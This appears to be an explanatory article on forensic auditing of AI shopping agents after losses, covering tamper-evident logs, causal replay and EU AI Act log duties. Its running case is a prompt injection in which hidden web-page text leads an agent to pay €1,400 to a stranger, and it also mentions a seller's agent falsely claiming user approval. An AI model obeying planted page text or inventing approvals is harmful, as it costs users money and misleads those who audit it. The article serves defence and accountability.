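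Even a log that stores approvals can be ambiguous. If it contains no approval for this payment, the user may never have approved it, or the software may have failed to record the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest marking when each phase of a task starts and ends, but treat the problem as open.

The framework is less helpful for the floods, because the agent stayed within its €200 limit both times and so broke no rule of this kind. Whether it should have checked the part number is a matter of judgment.

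An auditor can identify the responsible component only if the record links the action back through every agent and tool to the person who set the task, but many logs show only the agent that made the last call.

### Whether anyone can trust the log

An operator that faces a claim has a motive to edit its own log. Nian and colleagues rank protection against this on four levels:

| Level | Protection | What can still go wrong |
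|---|---|---|
| 0: none | None | Anyone with access can change entries unnoticed |
| 1: append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries | No code ties an entry to its original contents |
| 2: hash-chained | Changing one entry breaks the links after it | Someone who controls the whole log can rebuild the chain |
| 3: signed | Outsiders can verify the log themselves | Whoever holds the signing key can sign a rewritten log |

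In a hash chain, each entry carries a short code computed from its own contents and the previous entry's code:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is the entry, hᵢ is its code and H is the hash function. If someone changes the amount in entry 40 from €1,400 to €140, the codes for that entry and every later entry change.

The remaining gaps at levels 2 and 3 matter because the operator usually controls both the log and the key. The operator can close these gaps by sending the latest code to an outside company every hour, because a log rewritten later would not match the code that company holds. But no level protects against an entry that was false or missing from the start.

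Such protection still seems uncommon. In the works they reviewed, Wang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-evident records.

### The evidence behind the framework

Nian and colleagues support their position with results from three tools that search for evidence before an agent is deployed, while it is running, and after something has gone wrong.

The first tool scanned the code of six open-source agent projects without running them. It reported 617 security findings and classed 269 as critical. About 64% concerned agent tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Such tools are unlikely to leave a trustworthy record. But the scan measured security, and a project with many weaknesses could still keep good logs. The scanner rated only 134 of the findings as high-confidence, and six open-source projects are weak evidence about commercial agents.

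Aegis, a tool for running agents, checks each tool call before it happens and writes a signed, hash-chained log entry. Across 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model usually takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so an operator can't easily argue that good records would make its agent too slow. Aegis also blocked all 48 test attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, though the attack result is less informative because the researchers selected the attacks themselves. Aegis records which agent made a call, but not the full chain of delegation behind it.

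The third tool is for when the logs are missing. It slightly shifts agents' choice of words as they write, leaving a statistical signal that an auditor with the key can use to estimate which agent wrote which passage. In teams of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens correctly. When the researchers removed everything that identified the agents, accuracy fell to about 21.5% to 24.5%, though the other methods tested reached at most 4.2%. The tool might help show which agent in a team first wrote that the user had approved a payment. It works only if the operator installed it beforehand, and it can't recover a web page that nobody saved.

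The researchers built all three tools themselves, and they have not yet audited a deployed agent from start to finish. Their framework is a sensible list of what to record, but nobody has shown that it produces sound verdicts in practice.

### A record of the boiler purchase

For the boiler purchase, an auditor would want roughly the following:

| Event | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
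| The task starts | The user's exact request and €200 limit; the operator's instructions; the model's version and settings; the agent's tools and permissions |
| The agent searches | The query and the results, in order |
| The agent opens a page | The address, the time, a full copy of what the software received, and its hash |
| Another agent sends a message | The full text, the sender's verified identity and any signature |
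| The model chooses a step | Everything in its context at that moment, and its output |
| Software checks the step | The rule, the result, and what the user saw and answered if asked |
| The agent pays | The amount, the account and the payment service's reply |
| The task ends | The final reply to the user |

The copy of the page has to include text that a human visitor would not see, so a screenshot is not enough. If the software summarized the page, the record has to include both the page and the summary, because the model may have had only the summary when it paid.

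A hash takes up almost no space, but nobody can reconstruct a page from it. If the author of the repair guide has since corrected the part number, an auditor can use the hash to prove that the page changed, but not to find the old number. If someone else, such as the web host, has kept the old version, the auditor can check it against the hash to confirm that the agent read that version.

Storing the text an agent retrieves is cheap. If an agent reads 12 pages of 50 kilobytes each per task and the operator handles a million tasks a year, the pages add up to 600 gigabytes a year. At two euro cents per gigabyte a month, storing three years of pages costs €36 a month. Images and video would cost much more.

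With this record, an auditor can tell the four cases apart. If the agent ordered a different number from the one the stored table lists for the user's boiler, the agent misread the table. If the numbers match, the auditor has to check the manufacturer's list to find out whether the guide was wrong. A planted instruction will be visible in the stored page, and its account number will match the one on the payment. If the seller's message was false, the record will contain the seller's claim that the user approved, but no approval from the user.

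The buyer's record can't show why the seller's agent made that claim. The agent might have invented the approval or received false information from a third company, and only the seller's side has the log that would show which happened.

### Replaying the task

Finding hidden text in a page does not prove that the text caused the payment. To test that, an investigator restores everything the agent had at the time and replays the task many times with and without the text. A dummy payment tool replaces the real one so that no money moves.

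Language models are unreliable at reading a log and identifying the step that went wrong, although using them this way would require fewer resources. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) cites a benchmark on which the best method identified the right step only about 14% of the time.

An investigator also can't assume that the pages that look most relevant were the ones that mattered. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) had an agent answer 1,000 questions, then deleted each document it had read, one at a time, and reran the rest of the search. One question asked which party the sixth governor of Hawaii belonged to. The first useful document named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. Without that document, the agent didn't know whose party to look up.

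Across 23,322 such observations, a document's usefulness to a reader who saw nothing else was almost unrelated to its usefulness to the agent (rank correlation −0.026). About 36% of the documents looked useless alone but helped the search. The experiment used one small model and compared single runs, so some of those effects may be due to chance. Still, an investigator who tested only the pages that mention payments could miss a forum post that led the agent to the hostile page.

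Suppose the investigator runs 20 replays of each version of the task and gets these invented results:

| Change to the task | €1,400 payments in 20 replays |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Remove the hidden text | 0 |
| Remove an unrelated page | 13 |
| Replace the user's request with a neutral one | 11 |
| Replace the request and remove the hidden text | 0 |

With the hidden text, the agent pays 60% of the time (95% confidence interval 39% to 78%). Without it, the interval is 0% to 16%. The intervals don't overlap, so the text almost certainly makes the payment more likely. The versions with a neutral request follow a design from *AgentSentry* (2026), a defence that replays steps with the user's request masked, the retrieved content cleaned, or both. In these versions, the agent pays the stranger even though nobody has asked it to buy anything, so it is hard to blame the user's wording.

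Twenty replays are too few if the agent rarely obeys the text. Even if it paid in 4 of 200 replays with the text and in none of 200 without it, chance alone would produce a result that favourable to the claimant about 6% of the time. However, an attack that has succeeded once is often easy to repeat, as Dziemian and colleagues found in their competition.

Replays can also help with the floods. Suppose the agent orders the wrong part in 18 of 20 replays with the faulty guide, and in 5 of 20 without it because another website repeats the mistake. If p₁ is the rate with the guide and p₀ the rate without it, the share of wrong orders that depended on the guide is

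(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = (0.90 − 0.25) / 0.90 ≈ 72%

This assumes the guide never prevents a wrong order. A share of 72% would meet the usual US standard of "more likely than not", though more replays would make the estimate more precise.

Shah's method also lets an investigator swap the model, which could help with a claim against a developer. Even if better training stops only 40% of attacks in general, a replay might show that it would probably have stopped this one. If the developer could have released a better-trained model at the time, and that model pays in only 2 of 20 replays instead of 12, the same formula gives 83% for this page. The claimant would still have to prove that the developer was careless not to use that model.

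### What limits a replay

Models vary between runs even at their least random setting, because companies process many customers' requests together, which causes tiny rounding differences that can change the output. Shah therefore reports how often a replay reproduces the original action. *DriftGuard* (2026), which tests how an agent's stored memories affect its actions, reduces this variation by starting both versions from the same saved state with the same random seed. It runs three pairs and takes a majority vote.

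A small change can also lead the agent to different pages. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers removed a web agent's first choice and ran the task again. At the next step, the agent took the same action as in the original run only 28% of the time, and the pages reached in the two runs shared only about half their words. If an investigator relies on stored pages, the agent will soon request one that nobody saved.

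Starting the replay just before the payment avoids most of this but may miss an earlier cause. If the replay starts earlier, the agent also makes all its later choices afresh, so even a harmless first step can seem to matter. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which a fresh choice still clearly changes the outcome. In an example with a planted instruction, this is usually the step at which the agent decided to pay, before the payment itself.

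Model updates can make a faithful replay impossible. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues stress that a document's effect depends on the agent that reads it. If the developer has withdrawn the old version, a replay on its successor tests a different agent, which may well have learned to ignore the attack. Developers could solve this by keeping old versions available to investigators for as long as people can sue.

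Like NeuroTaint's test, replaying the task with one page removed at a time can miss the cause when two pages carry the same hidden text. Testing every combination of ten pages would take 1,024 versions of the task, or 20,480 runs if each version is replayed 20 times.

Shah instead samples combinations of steps and averages how much each step adds, a method from game theory called the Shapley value. In a simulated case where two of three steps had to go wrong together, those two scored 0.44 and 0.45, and the third scored almost zero. An investigator could apply the same method to pages. But two pages would get equal scores whether both were needed or either would have been enough, so the investigator should also report the result of removing each page alone.

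### What the EU AI Act requires companies to keep

The EU's AI Act will require logs only from AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, these include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must cover events relevant to identifying risks and major modifications, and to monitoring the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the database searched and the people who verified the result. It does not expressly require an agent that researches job applicants to store the pages it reads, but it does require traceability suited to the system's purpose,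 which a regulator could reasonably interpret as covering those pages.

The company that sells such a hiring agent is its provider, and the employer that uses it is the deployer. Under *Article 19*, as activeMind.legal reproduces it, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Deployers have a similar duty under Article 26, but people who use an agent for purely personal purposes do not. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* lists proof of log retention among the things smaller companies tend to overlook.

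None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, moved the start date to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to August 2, 2028 for those in regulated products. Systems already on the market by their start date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. An employer could therefore use a hiring agent released in November 2027 for years without these logs.

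Buying boiler parts is not on the high-risk list, so the operator of an ordinary shopping agent will have no logging duty under these articles. The owner of the flooded kitchen therefore can't rely on the AI Act to trigger the product liability directive's presumption about missing logs. Court-ordered disclosure won't help much either if the operator never recorded what its agent read.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short compared with the time people have to sue. Under the product liability directive, claimants generally have three years from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. A company could obey the AI Act and still delete the log long before a claim arrives.

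### Who holds the logs and who may see them

The full record may be split among several companies. The operator usually has the agent's context and tool calls, the payment service has a record of the transfer, and the developer may have a log of the model's inputs and outputs. If the browser runs on the user's computer, as Perplexity's Comet does, some of the evidence may be there. Nian and colleagues list combining several companies' partial logs into one verdict, without any company seeing everything, as an unsolved problem.

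In the EU, users can request a copy of their personal data, normally within a month. The copy should include their request to the agent, their messages and the payment, but an operator could argue that a web page about boilers is not data about the user. A neighbour whose flat also flooded can request even less, since the log may not mention them.

In the United States, a claimant usually has to file a lawsuit before a company must hand over its records. A company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence. If it loses electronic records, however, a federal court can generally presume that they were unfavourable to the company only if it meant to deprive the other side of them. Anyone whose agent has caused a loss should therefore promptly ask the operator in writing to keep the record.

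Operators also have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of a log. Their standing instructions and filters may be trade secrets, and publishing them could help attackers. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person whose credit was checked may see. A shopping agent's stored web page and payment entry contain few of the operator's secrets, so the operator should have little reason to withhold them.

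Privacy is harder to protect, because a full record contains the user's private messages and any personal data on the pages the agent retrieved. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that comprehensive records can conflict with the GDPR's principle of collecting no more data than necessary, but do not resolve this. An operator could encrypt the page copies and delete most of them after a few months, but keep those that led to a payment, a deletion or a message to an outsider until the time for claims has passed. That would preserve the evidence most likely to matter without keeping every page for that long.

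### Who should conduct the audit

The operator's own staff can start on the day of the complaint, see the whole record and replay the task on the original system. But they have an interest in blaming the page's author or the user. An outside auditor is more credible, but needs the operator to grant access and usually needs someone to pay for the work. No one will hire a team of specialists to investigate a €1,400 loss, but an insurer that has paid for a badly flooded building might hire one.

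Regulators can compel companies to cooperate. The July regulation gives the European Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most of the rest. The AI Office can order a company to explain its system and retain data, inspect its premises, copy its records and appoint independent auditors. Companies that refuse to submit to an investigation face penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

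These powers serve to enforce the AI Act, which imposes few duties on an ordinary shopping agent. The AI Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the act, so a victim can't count on obtaining the evidence for a compensation claim. It does publish the main content of its decisions against companies, from which victims may at least learn what to ask for in court.

For a single small loss, an internal audit is the only realistic choice. The operator can make it more trustworthy by giving the user the stored page and the replay counts for someone else to check. When two operators blame each other's agents, neither should investigate alone, and an independent auditor with access to both logs is worth the cost. A regulator is most useful when the same page or weakness has harmed thousands of users, since no individual complaint would reveal the pattern.
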